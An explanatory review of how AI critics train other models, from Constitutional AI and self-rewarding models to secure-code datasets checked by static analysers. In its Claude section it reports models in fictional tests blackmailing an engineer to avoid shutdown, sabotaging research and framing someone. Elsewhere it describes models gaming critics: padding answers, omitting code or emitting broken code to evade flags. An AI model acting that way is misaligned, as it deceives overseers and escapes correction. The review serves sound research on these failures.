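In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, sees the conversation, both answers and a principle drawn from a second list of 16. It has to choose the better answer, A or B. The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to the two letters as a graded label:

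label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Constitutional AI then trains a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The model gives any answer a score, which serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Comparing two answers can hide a flaw that judging one answer alone could reveal. If both answers contain the same flaw, which is more likely because the same model wrote them, no label can penalise it. If only one has the flaw and the feedback model doesn't detect it, the label will depend on something else, such as politeness. The preference model then learns to reward politeness, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more polite. The feedback model is separate from the generator, but they probably share many misconceptions because both come from the same series of pretrained models.

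Using 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one. Varying the principle averages out the quirks of any single wording, but it doesn't remove a misjudgement that the feedback model makes under all 16.

In a variant, the helpful assistant acted as the feedback model and reasoned step by step before choosing. Its labels were close to 0 or 1, and training on them led to extreme responses, so the researchers restricted the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. In a standard preference model, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to a difference of 0.41. The restriction weakens the labels without changing which answer they favour, so a systematic mistake still pushes the generator in the same direction.

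### What happened over successive revisions

Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The scores came from preference models trained only on human feedback, not from the critic. Bai and colleagues caution that such scores become less reliable as they get higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular models even in five recent, high-quality reward models. Part of the rise in harmlessness scores from later revisions may therefore reflect style. When Bai and colleagues read samples themselves, they found that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements.

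The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In a published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the assistant's first answer gives practical tips. The first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks. In the second critique, the model describes this answer as perfect. In the third, it recommends stating that theft is illegal, which the answer already did. In the fourth, it writes that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and the final revision leaves out the legal point. Nothing in the request suggests that the user is a child, but one of the 16 principles concerns whether an answer suits young children, so the critic was probably following an instruction that did not fit the conversation.

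Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Written critiques improved the harmlessness scores of smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. For large models, most of the benefit seems to come from the instruction to remove harmful content. This would explain why inaccurate critiques did so little damage, but it also means a critique may not show why the text changed. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

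The second stage showed signs of over-optimisation. With too much reinforcement learning, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One model ended its reply to a question about white superiority by assuring the user of their worth. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and this seemed to help. They relied on reading outputs both to find the problem and to judge the fix.

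### Which results rest on human raters

The main results come from crowdworkers who talked with the models and chose between pairs of responses. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. They judged the model from the first stage less harmful than the helpful assistant but more harmful than a model trained on human harmlessness labels. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional model was less harmful than both, and it almost never gave evasive refusals.

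The comparison was somewhat unfair to the rival. Its training labels came from workers who had chosen only the more harmless response, which rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new comparisons, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The constitutional model, unlike the rival, had been built with this standard in mind.

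Another measure did not depend on that instruction. The researchers trained a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful people thought they had been at provoking harmful responses. On 64 hand-picked prompts, predicted harmfulness fell during training for both the constitutional model and the model it was compared with. This supports the claim that AI labels can reduce harm, but not that they work better than human labels.

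### A smaller model and its emojis

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, which is less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest model. The model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful questions, and Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the resulting conversations. In the second stage, the preference labels came from a different and stronger model, GPT-4o, which chose the less harmful answer in each of 5,000 training pairs. Zhang trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without a separate preference model.

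The share of attacks that produced harmful responses fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation scored out of 10, was 5.46, compared with 6.05 for a version of Llama trained only to follow instructions. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by a full point.

The trained model also got stuck repeating polite closing lines that wished the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences. Zhang reused Bai and colleagues' principles, which cover harm but not repetition. A critic could follow them perfectly and still leave the emojis in, so this failure doesn't require a shared blind spot.

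Zhang suggests having a stronger model clean the revisions, and concludes that the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models. The experiment cannot establish that conclusion, because it tested only one model size and used a training method different from Anthropic's.

### One model writes and scores

Constitutional AI trains its preference model once and then leaves it fixed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses one model as both generator and critic, so training changes both.

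"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers. A model wrote the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. In each round, the current model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times, out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

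GPT-4 judged the results. It rated the model after one round above the starting model in 55.5% of comparisons and below it in 11.7%, with ties in the rest. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over two rounds.

The critic seemed to improve as well. It agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 65.1% of the time before it saw the scoring examples, 78.7% afterwards, and 80.4% and 81.7% after the first and second rounds of self-training. Most of the gain therefore came from the scoring examples, which were filtered using human rankings. The test also used answers written by people, so it cannot show whether the model got better at finding faults in its own answers.

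Over the same two rounds, the average length of the model's answers more than doubled. If the model and GPT-4 both favour long answers, self-training would raise GPT-4's ratings without a matching rise in quality. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed, and leave open whether reward hacking occurred. Their blind human comparison agreed with GPT-4, but it covered only 50 prompts and the researchers were the raters. The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning, where correctness is easiest to define, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% during self-training. The researchers suggest this is because the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and because their starting data contained few reasoning tasks.

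*CREAM* (2024) warns that when a model labels its own preference data, treating those labels as certain can produce overconfident mistakes and spread the model's biases. It proposes ranking the answers again with the previous round's model and giving less weight to pairs that the two models rank differently. This reduces the influence of unstable labels, but it misses a bias that lasts from one round to the next, because both models' rankings will reflect it.

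According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), when the critic stops improving, the generator begins to exploit its weaknesses. Another method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore trains the model's judging as well. *AudioRSI* (2026) offers some support for updating the critic. Models that answered questions about audio scored higher on an unseen test when the critic was updated along with the generator than when an outside judge stayed fixed, and training did not collapse. In the regression model, a critic that followed the generator could no longer hold the estimate in place, but *AudioRSI* shows that such a loop can still improve a language model, at least for one training run.

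*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a simpler version in which the reward is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Training on this reward is a form of the sharpening described earlier, which makes a model more consistent with its own preferences whether or not they are right.

### Claude's training data in 2026

Anthropic's constitution has changed a lot since 2022. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the early version as a collection of rules from authoritative sources, written for an AI judge. The current one addresses Claude directly, gives reasons for every value and relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. It is about 34,000 tokens (word fragments) long.

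*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this document to make training data. The researchers were trying to fix a failure seen in fictional test scenarios, where Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Their first attempt was close to ordinary filtering. Claude generated scenarios similar to the tests, each offering the assistant an unethical way to reach its goal, and a model judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take it. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in such situations. They did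 not test this explanation, but if it is right, the two models shared a blind spot in the training of a commercial model.

The judge had a different limitation. It checked what the assistant did, but the training also depended on the assistant's reasons. The transcripts the judge accepted showed acceptable behavior, but often without any ethical reasoning. When the researchers added instructions that encouraged such reasoning while Claude wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training, misalignment fell to about 3%.

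In the most efficient dataset, "difficult advice," a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude advises them; the AI itself never faces temptation. Claude invented the dilemmas from sections of the constitution, improved the prompts, and drafted responses under an instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read each transcript alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section better. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misalignment to about 1%. Reaching that rate with scenarios that resembled the tests took 85 million tokens. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%.

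Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Claude planned the types of document, wrote drafts, rewrote them in a fresh context and scored them for consistency with the constitution, and low-scoring documents were left out. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. However, if Claude misunderstood a passage of the constitution, the same misunderstanding could persist through the writing, rewriting and scoring.

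The evaluations provide the main protection against that. The blackmail tests and two related ones, on sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, were very different from the advice and document data. Anthropic also published the scenarios only after the models had finished pretraining, so the pretraining data could not have included them. The tests were barely independent of the first dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

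Anthropic also used a broader automated assessment of alignment, which is separate from the training data but still relies on automated judgement. Kutasov and colleagues caution that a score of 0% on the existing tests does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran new simulations to search for such behaviour in frontier models from six developers, including its own. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data that pass one model's safety screen can still make another model misaligned.

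Other projects have used similar pipelines. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was shown a constitution while answering questions, and a Claude model then judged its answers during reinforcement learning. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 as generator, rewriter and scorer. It also included a control dataset, made with almost the same pipeline but based on a fictional handbook that covers careful work and not ethics. Comparing the two datasets can separate the effect of the constitution's values from the effect of training on polished text.

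### What written rules add

A critic can improve a generator even when the two have the same weights. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the helpful assistant could already identify breaking into a neighbour's wifi as an invasion of privacy, but it did not apply this when it answered because its training had rewarded helpfulness alone. An instruction to look for harm gave the critic a different standard from the generator's. In the terms of the regression model, the critic's centre was no longer the generator's starting point, so training on the critic's output could move the generator.

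Anthropic's rewriting step is good evidence for this. The same model wrote the first response and the rewrite, yet adding the rewrite cut misalignment from 19% to about 1%. The model had already been told to follow the constitution when it wrote the first response, so a second pass with the relevant section in view improved on what the general instruction achieved.

More specific rules may help more than general principles. *Statutory AI* (2026) applied four rounds of critique and revision without retraining. As scored by two judge models outside the loop, general constitutional principles lowered the tested models' vulnerability by at least 42 percentage points, and legal rules by at least 52. The exact rates differed between the judges, but legal rules did better under both.

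Bai and colleagues note that sixteen short principles contain very little information. Nearly everything the critic knows about what is harmful must therefore come from its original training. The principles do not help with a harm that neither they nor the training data describe.

### What counts as correct

When the target is a value judgement, "wrong answer accepted" can mean two things. The critic may misapply the principle, or it may apply the principle correctly when the principle itself leaves something out. Suppose that people have agreed on a set of unacceptable answers. The constitution covers a share c of them, and the critic misses a share m of those it covers. If the critic accepts everything the constitution does not cover, then

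β = (1 − c) + cm

With c = 0.8 and m = 0.05, β is 24%. A perfect critic would lower it only to 20%, while extending the constitution to cover 90% of the unacceptable answers would lower it to 14.5%. Improving the rules would therefore help more than improving the critic, and replacing the critic with a model from another developer would change little.

In practice, people often disagree about which answers are unacceptable, and the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that models given the same principle may disagree about whether it applies to a case, or about which of two responses it supports. A constitution's effect therefore depends on which model interprets it. People can use these disagreements to find principles that need revising, but agreement is weaker evidence that a principle is clear, since models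 often make the same mistakes.

A critic can also be too strict. *Reflect* (2026) has a model check its answers against a constitution and revise them. The model tended to report violations that a separate judge did not find, and some revisions could introduce new violations. The judge was not a reliable standard either, since it probably favoured answers that explicitly listed every principle, which a good answer need not do.

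One response is to write more detailed rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses a separate constitution for each category of harmful content. The one for harassment has over 300 lines, and each rule is meant to settle a borderline case. This leaves less room for interpretation, but someone still has to decide the borderline cases and anticipate new ones.

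*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing principles with human decisions about particular cases, from a range of contexts and cultures, much as courts interpret a law through precedents. If developers kept some of those cases out of the pipeline, they could measure how often the critic departs from the human decisions. This would be a partial check on the critic, and only against the values of the people who decided the cases. Developers can also retrain critics on tasks with checkable answers, but skill at those tasks may not carry over to moral judgement. The problem is smaller when a test can show whether a rule was met, as with constitutions for secure code, where developers can attack the finished program and see whether the attack works.

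## Building secure-code datasets with critics

A program can do everything its user asked for and still be open to attack. For example, a Python function might report a file's type by inserting the filename into a command that the operating system's shell runs. This works for a file called "notes.txt". But if an attacker names the file "notes.txt; rm -r *", the shell reports the type and then deletes other files. Functional tests would miss this because they use ordinary filenames. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of real feature requests on which a coding agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of tasks, but working and secure code for only 11.8%.

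The flaw above is command injection, number 78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. An attack can confirm a suspected flaw, but writing one for every program takes a lot of work, so most pipelines rely on critics that are easier to apply. Some use language models, and others use a static analyser, a program that searches source code for known vulnerability patterns without running it.

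A static analyser does not learn from the generator's training text, so it is less likely to share the generator's misconceptions. But it can flag only what its rules describe. Judging by the regression model, retraining could teach the generator to write whatever the analyser does not flag, whether or not the code is secure.

### Constitutions that choose the topics

In *AlquistCoder* (2025), Kobza, Černý and colleagues adapted constitutional methods to secure code. They built the AlquistCoder assistant for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which some university teams attack coding assistants and others defend them. Amazon gave the defenders an eight-billion-parameter model and barred them from running static analysers inside the finished assistant. An analyser could therefore help only during development, mainly through the training data.

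AlquistCoder's constitutions are lists of entries to insert into prompts, whereas Anthropic's original constitution told the critic what to look for. One lists algorithms, for example, and others list security topics and CWE types. The list behind the data on user intentions has over 700 entries, from sorting algorithms to spyware. The pipeline draws entries from the relevant lists and inserts them into a template. The constitutions thus determine how varied the data are, and a weakness type missing from the lists will be rare in the data however good the critic is. Secure code is defined in the instructions given to the generator and the critics, not in the constitutions.

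The data on vulnerable code come from a chain of models:

1. Mistral Large 2 writes a program of 100 to 300 lines that contains a weakness of the chosen CWE type.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a user request that could lead to such a program.
3. Claude writes a patched version of the program as the answer to that request.
4. Amazon CodeGuru Security, a static analyser, scans the patch, and the pipeline generates a new one if necessary.

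For most other code-heavy tasks, DeepSeek R1 writes the answers and also judges the harder examples. Claude judges the easier ones, and each model rewrites the examples it judges to be wrong. CodeGuru then scans any code for vulnerabilities. If it reports one, Claude uses the report to attempt a repair, and the pipeline discards the example if CodeGuru still flags it. The pipeline also discards near-duplicates and any problem that takes the judge more than 15,000 tokens of reasoning, which probably removes some of the hardest problems. The researchers read 200 random examples from each dataset and regenerated the dataset if they found faults.

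The same models write the code and judge whether it is correct, and Kobza and colleagues do not report how often the models accept wrong answers. CodeGuru is a more independent critic, but it checks only for security problems.

### Turning an analyser's verdicts into preferences

The team fine-tuned Amazon's model on about 700,000 examples, roughly 500,000 of them synthetic, and then trained it on 22,000 preference pairs with DPO. For many of the secure-coding pairs, Claude and the fine-tuned model answered the same prompt. If Claude's code was safe and the model's was vulnerable, Claude's answer was preferred. If the model's answer was already safe or contained no code, the pipeline could still pair a vulnerable program from Claude with Claude's repaired version, which was preferred.

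These pairs cannot penalise a flaw that CodeGuru does not detect, and they can reward one. If Claude's program has an undetected flaw and the model's program has a detected one, the pair trains the model to prefer the program with the undetected flaw.

On the team's own secure-coding test, the share of safe answers rose from 42.8% for Amazon's original model to 73.6% after fine-tuning and 91.2% after preference training. The rate at which an automated attacker succeeded in eliciting vulnerable code fell from 38.8% to 9.2%. CodeGuru determined all these scores. They also include the effect of a small classifier, trained on CodeGuru's results, that checks the assistant's answers and can trigger up to two rewrites. On code from the contest, this classifier missed 34% of the vulnerabilities that CodeGuru flagged.

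CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, provides better evidence because it has its own detection tool. AlquistCoder passed 94.0% of the instruction tests and 89.5% of the code-completion tests, compared with 62.7% and 49.9% for GPT-4. The trained model scored almost as well without the classifiers around it, so most of its performance came from training. But the team published no CyberSecEval score for Amazon's original model, so the size of the improvement on this benchmark is unknown.

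A rival team in the contest, Naik, Xie and colleagues, saw a model exploit this kind of critic. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable* (2025), they chose CodeGuru because the tournaments used it for scoring. Their reinforcement-learning reward combined CodeGuru's verdict with a language model's ratings of safety and helpfulness. The model began writing much longer answers because these drew fewer flags, so the researchers penalised any answer over 800 tokens. They also reduced the reward for answers that left out necessary code, since an answer without code has no vulnerabilities to find.

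### Repeated revision with analyser feedback

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes DiSCo, a dataset of 9,987 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs covering 431 CWE types. GPT-4o wrote both programs in every pair. Each prompt combined one of 534 known security issues with one of 75 Python libraries and requested a vulnerable program, a fixed version with minimal changes, an explanation of each, and a short instruction that could lead to either.

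Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, then scanned the supposedly secure programs and flagged 37.4% of them. GPT-4o received the reports and revised its code, which cut the flagged share to 12.7% after one revision and 9.4% after three. Some of the 534 issues came from the analysers' own documentation, so these shares may not reflect how often GPT-4o leaves vulnerabilities that the tools have no rules for.

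The team used one revision in the final dataset because further revisions produced over-engineered code. The file-type function described above is a published example. After one revision, it still passed the filename to the shell. After three, it ran the command without a shell, which removes the vulnerability, but it also had two layers of error handling and put quotation marks around unusual filenames. Without a shell to strip the quotation marks, the function would look for the wrong file whenever a name contained a space, and neither analyser tests for that kind of fault.

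The researchers trained StarCoder2, an open coding model with seven billion weights, on several versions of the dataset. Before this training, CodeQL and Bandit flagged 56.3% of the model's programs on a security benchmark, and the model solved 33.2% of ordinary coding problems on the first attempt.

| Revision of the "secure" programs | Flagged in the dataset | Flagged in the trained model's code | Ordinary coding problems solved |
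|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, flagged pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

The first revision made the trained model much more secure. After that, reducing the critic-measured error in the data, even to zero, did not improve security further, and three rounds of revision lowered the model's score on ordinary problems by 2.4 points.

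GPT-4o's example programs often contained passwords written directly into the code, and this weakness was still common in StarCoder2's output after training. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* attributes this to the examples that remained in the dataset after revision. The analysers had a rule for this weakness, but the pipeline kept examples they had flagged, so the weakness was not a blind spot.

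Even so, the student, StarCoder2, became more secure than its teacher, GPT-4o, by the analysers' measure. On the same benchmark, they flagged 11.4% of StarCoder2's programs and 53.2% of GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o's prompt mentioned security. The analysers had supplied information that GPT-4o did not apply by itself.

### Training on the tokens that changed

A secure program and its insecure counterpart may differ in only a few places, such as whether a web request checks the server's certificate. Standard preference training compares the probabilities of whole answers, so the text they share weakens the training signal. Localised preference optimisation (LPO), developed alongside DiSCo, compares only the tokens that differ, which a text-comparison program finds. These tokens make up 26.1% of the average secure program and 15.6% of the average insecure one.

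The model first learns to write a security explanation followed by the secure program. LPO then minimises

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α · S₀

Δ = b · (S₊/L₊ − S₋/L₋)

S₊ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens found only in the secure program, S₋ is the same sum for the insecure program, and L₊ and L₋ are the lengths of the two programs. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b sets the scale. The first part of the loss rewards the model for making the secure tokens more probable than the insecure ones, and its effect fades once Δ exceeds the margin γ. The second part is the regulariser, in which α weights S₀, the log-probability of the explanation and the rest of the secure program.

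Without the regulariser, the loss depends only on where the two programs differ, so training can damage the code they share, including most of what makes them run, without increasing the loss. The models drifted towards incoherent programs and text that does not parse as code, in which an analyser may find no vulnerabilities. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* calls this reward hacking, but CodeQL and Bandit gave no reward during training, because the pairs had been set beforehand. The loss no longer penalised changes that broke the program, and the analysers do not measure whether a program works.

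In the StarCoder2 experiment, removing the regulariser lowered the flagged share from 11.4% to 8.0%, which made the model the most secure by the analysers' measure. But it solved only 27.4% of ordinary problems, fewer than before any training. The flagged share covers only valid programs, and a valid program that fails at its task still counts as secure if it isn't flagged. The training also needed its focus on changed tokens, because without it the flagged share was 32.0%, no better than after fine-tuning alone.

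The comparison program does not distinguish security fixes from other changes. If GPT-4o adds error handling along with a security fix, LPO promotes both. This may be one reason the trained models sometimes added needless error handling.

### A critic trained on known vulnerabilities

Static analysers are slow, and many cannot process a code fragment that does not compile. This makes them hard to use as critics in reinforcement learning, which needs thousands of new programs checked at every step. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, as the critic. They used labelled examples of vulnerable and safe code, mostly from real software projects, so the critic learned partly from flaws that human developers had found and fixed.

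Across four test sets, the critic caught 81.2% of vulnerable programs, so its false-acceptance rate β was about 19%. Only 59.4% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. If half the test programs were vulnerable, it would have accepted only about 44% of the safe ones. Passing the critic would still cut the odds that a program is vulnerable by more than half. The critic accepts a larger share of safe programs than of vulnerable ones, and Rad and colleagues found that this is enough for reinforcement learning to work if the critic's mistakes are random.

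The critic's mistakes may not be random, however. Each training prompt is meant to elicit one CWE type, and the critic's instructions name that type. Naming it made the critic more accurate, but a program that avoids the named weakness and introduces another may still earn the full reward.

An empty program would also pass. Wu and colleagues therefore compared each new program with the one the original model wrote for the same prompt:

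reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is 1 if the answer has the right layout. Security is 2 if the critic accepts the program and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and −2 otherwise. Similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the two programs' structures match. An accepted program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An accepted empty program scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, which is less than the 2 points for a vulnerable program of normal length.

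This reward is computed without running the program. It relies on the assumption that code resembling the original still works, and it gives no credit for fixing an original that didn't. The assumption held up reasonably well in tests on three models. The share of programs that passed CyberSecEval's security checks rose by 6 to 9 points, and average functionality changed by no more than about 2 points. On CWEval, which tests each program for both functionality and security, the three models' security scores rose by 1, 5 and 9 points.

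### Tests that decide which lessons to keep

PRECEPT runs tests inside the loop. It improves a library of written security principles that a coding agent reads while it works, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Guo and colleagues tested it with the agents Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the open model Qwen3.6.

They first showed that the agents could fix vulnerabilities but did not retain the lesson. When shown a failing security test, the agents repaired their code in 85.7% of cases. When given another task with the same CWE type in a later session, they introduced the weakness again 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

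PRECEPT's library starts with published principles, mostly from OWASP, a nonprofit that produces security guidance. It then evolves in steps:

1. The agent attempts 507 training tasks, each of which has functional tests and security tests.
2. Separate instances of the same model diagnose the failures. A principle may be missing, or the agent may have left it unread, misapplied it or applied it so strictly that the program rejects valid input.
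3. These instances draft a revision that describes where a principle applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow.
4. The agent runs the tasks again with the old and new libraries, and a statistical rule based on the test results decides whether to keep the revision.

The rule rejects a revision if the rate of working code is clearly more than three points below that of the agent without a library. It accepts revisions with only small gains, so some useless ones get through.

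The generator and critic use the same model here, so they may misunderstand a failure in the same way. However, the critic cannot add a principle on its own. It can reject a revision that passes the tests, but it cannot accept one that fails. When the researchers removed this rule in an experiment with Qwen Code and kept every usable revision, 90.0% of the agent's working code was secure after 20 steps, compared with 96.4% with the rule. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the difference may be chance.

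On new tasks from the same benchmark, the full libraries raised the secure share of working code from 80–82% to 97–98.5%, and the agents wrote at least as much working code as before. The benchmark's own security tests both guided the revisions and produced these scores, so an attack missing from those tests would affect neither. On CWEval's Python tasks, which have different tests, one of the libraries raised the secure share from 70.2% to 88.6%, but in several other languages it made the agent write less working code.

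A principle can also be applied where it doesn't fit. Codex's library included one, drawn from failures involving exposed data, that recommended a particular way to fill in text templates. Codex applied it to web templates that used a different notation and produced "Hello, {Alice}!" instead of "Hello, Alice!". On feature requests in real software projects, no library made a significant difference. About 13% of working code was secure with or without one, partly because many of the flaws depended on details of a single project.

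### When the same tool filters and scores

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, and an analyser detects the flaws in 300 of them but misses those in another 200. It reports that 30% are insecure, when the true figure is 50%. Training the model on data filtered by this analyser might then eliminate 270 of the detected flaws, which lowers the true figure to 23%. Alternatively, the model might learn to write those 270 flaws in a form that the analyser's rules don't match, which leaves the true figure at 50%. The analyser reports 3% in both cases, so only a different evaluator can distinguish them.

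Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of evaluation in *Secure-Instruct*. In their pipeline, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs from the descriptions of 44 CWE types, and the static analysers CodeQL and SonarQube check them. When the researchers requested vulnerable programs, the two tools agreed on a vulnerability in only 475 of 1,560. In the rest, either the model had failed to write the flaw or at least one tool had missed it, and the pipeline cannot distinguish these cases. The researchers used those 475 to build pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs, which cover 25 of the 44 types, so the filter narrowed the data towards flaws that both tools detect. A larger dataset contains 15,600 programs that were written to be secure and passed both tools.

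The table compares the evaluators across all the pipelines.

| Pipeline | Generator | Critic | Final evaluator of security | Does the critic also score the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobza and colleagues, AlquistCoder | DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 | DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CodeGuru | CodeGuru; CyberSecEval 2's tool | **Yes** on the team's own tests; no on CyberSecEval 2 |
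| Naik and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large (repairs) | CodeGuru | CodeGuru, in the tournaments | **Yes** |
| *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, DiSCo | GPT-4o | CodeQL, Bandit | CodeQL, Bandit | **Yes** |
| Li and colleagues, Secure-Instruct | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CodeQL, SonarQube | CodeQL on CWEBench; executed tests on CWEval | **Yes** on CWEBench; no on CWEval |
| Wu and colleagues, reward model | The model in training | Trained 8B critic | CyberSecEval's tool; executed tests on CWEval | No |
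| Guo and colleagues, PRECEPT | Agents running Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.6 for diagnosis, executed tests for acceptance | Executed tests on new tasks; executed tests on CWEval | **Same kind of tests** on the main benchmark; no on CWEval |

Secure-Instruct's results depended on the evaluator. After training on the larger dataset, all four models improved on CWEBench, the team's own benchmark, which uses CodeQL to determine whether a program is secure. Only two improved on CWEval, which tests security by running the code.

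| Model | Secure according to CodeQL, before and after | Passed executed security tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% → 69.8% | 17.8% → 33.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 66.4% | 20.4% → 27.9% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% → 57.0% | 17.9% → 16.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% → 67.5% | 16.2% → 15.5% |

There are other possible explanations besides CodeQL's blind spots. The benchmarks contain different tasks, and CodeGen2 and StarCoder-1B are weak at programming, so some of their code may fail the security tests because it doesn't run properly.

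Two earlier training methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, show a starker split between security measures. Wu and colleagues applied each to three models. In all six cases, the share of code rated secure rose under CyberSecEval's tool but fell on CWEval's tests, which run the code. Functionality also fell in all six. With ProSec, for instance, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from 62% to 72% on CyberSecEval's security measure and from 33% to 15% on CWEval's. SafeCoder's training data came from real code fixes and had not been filtered with CyberSecEval's tool, so evaluating a model with a tool that didn't filter its training data is not always enough. Such a tool can still count broken code as secure if it never runs the program.

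Li and colleagues also checked CodeQL by reading 291 programs it had passed, and judged all of them secure. With a sample of that size, about 1% of the programs it passed could still be vulnerable. The result supports CodeQL's verdicts on CWEBench, but the team had adapted 36 of the benchmark's 93 scenarios from examples in CodeQL's repository, on which its rules should work best.

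## What independent checks find in code that passed the critic

CodeQL missed nothing in Li and colleagues' check, but *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found that CodeQL did much worse on 2,341 Python tasks from two other collections.

Dai and colleagues tested four methods for making models write safer code. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune a model on secure and insecure programs. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of tokens as it writes. PromSec keeps rewriting the prompt until the analyser Bandit reports no vulnerabilities. They ran unit tests and three analysers, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, on the same programs, whereas earlier evaluations had usually measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another.

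The analysers disagreed widely. After SafeCoder's training, CodeQL rated 98.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs secure on one collection, while Bandit rated 74.8% secure and Bearer 65.4%. CodeQL gave the untrained models scores near 100%, which left almost no room to measure improvement. Dai and colleagues conclude that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of vulnerabilities.

The other analysers' extra reports might have been false alarms, so the researchers also checked by hand a random sample of programs from a version of the Mistral model trained with SVEN. Of the 42 programs in the published results, 21 were vulnerable. Two language models judged the same programs.

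| Critic | Vulnerable programs missed (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 19 | 0 |
| Bandit | 18 | 2 |
| Bearer | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0 | 21 |

In this sample, CodeQL missed far more than 20%. Filtering with it would have left 40 programs, 19 of them vulnerable, lowering the vulnerable share only from 50% to 47.5%. Llama flagged every program, so it did not separate vulnerable programs from safe ones. Qwen did little better, and once reported that a program leaked secrets through a log that did not exist. The sample is small and comes from one model, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

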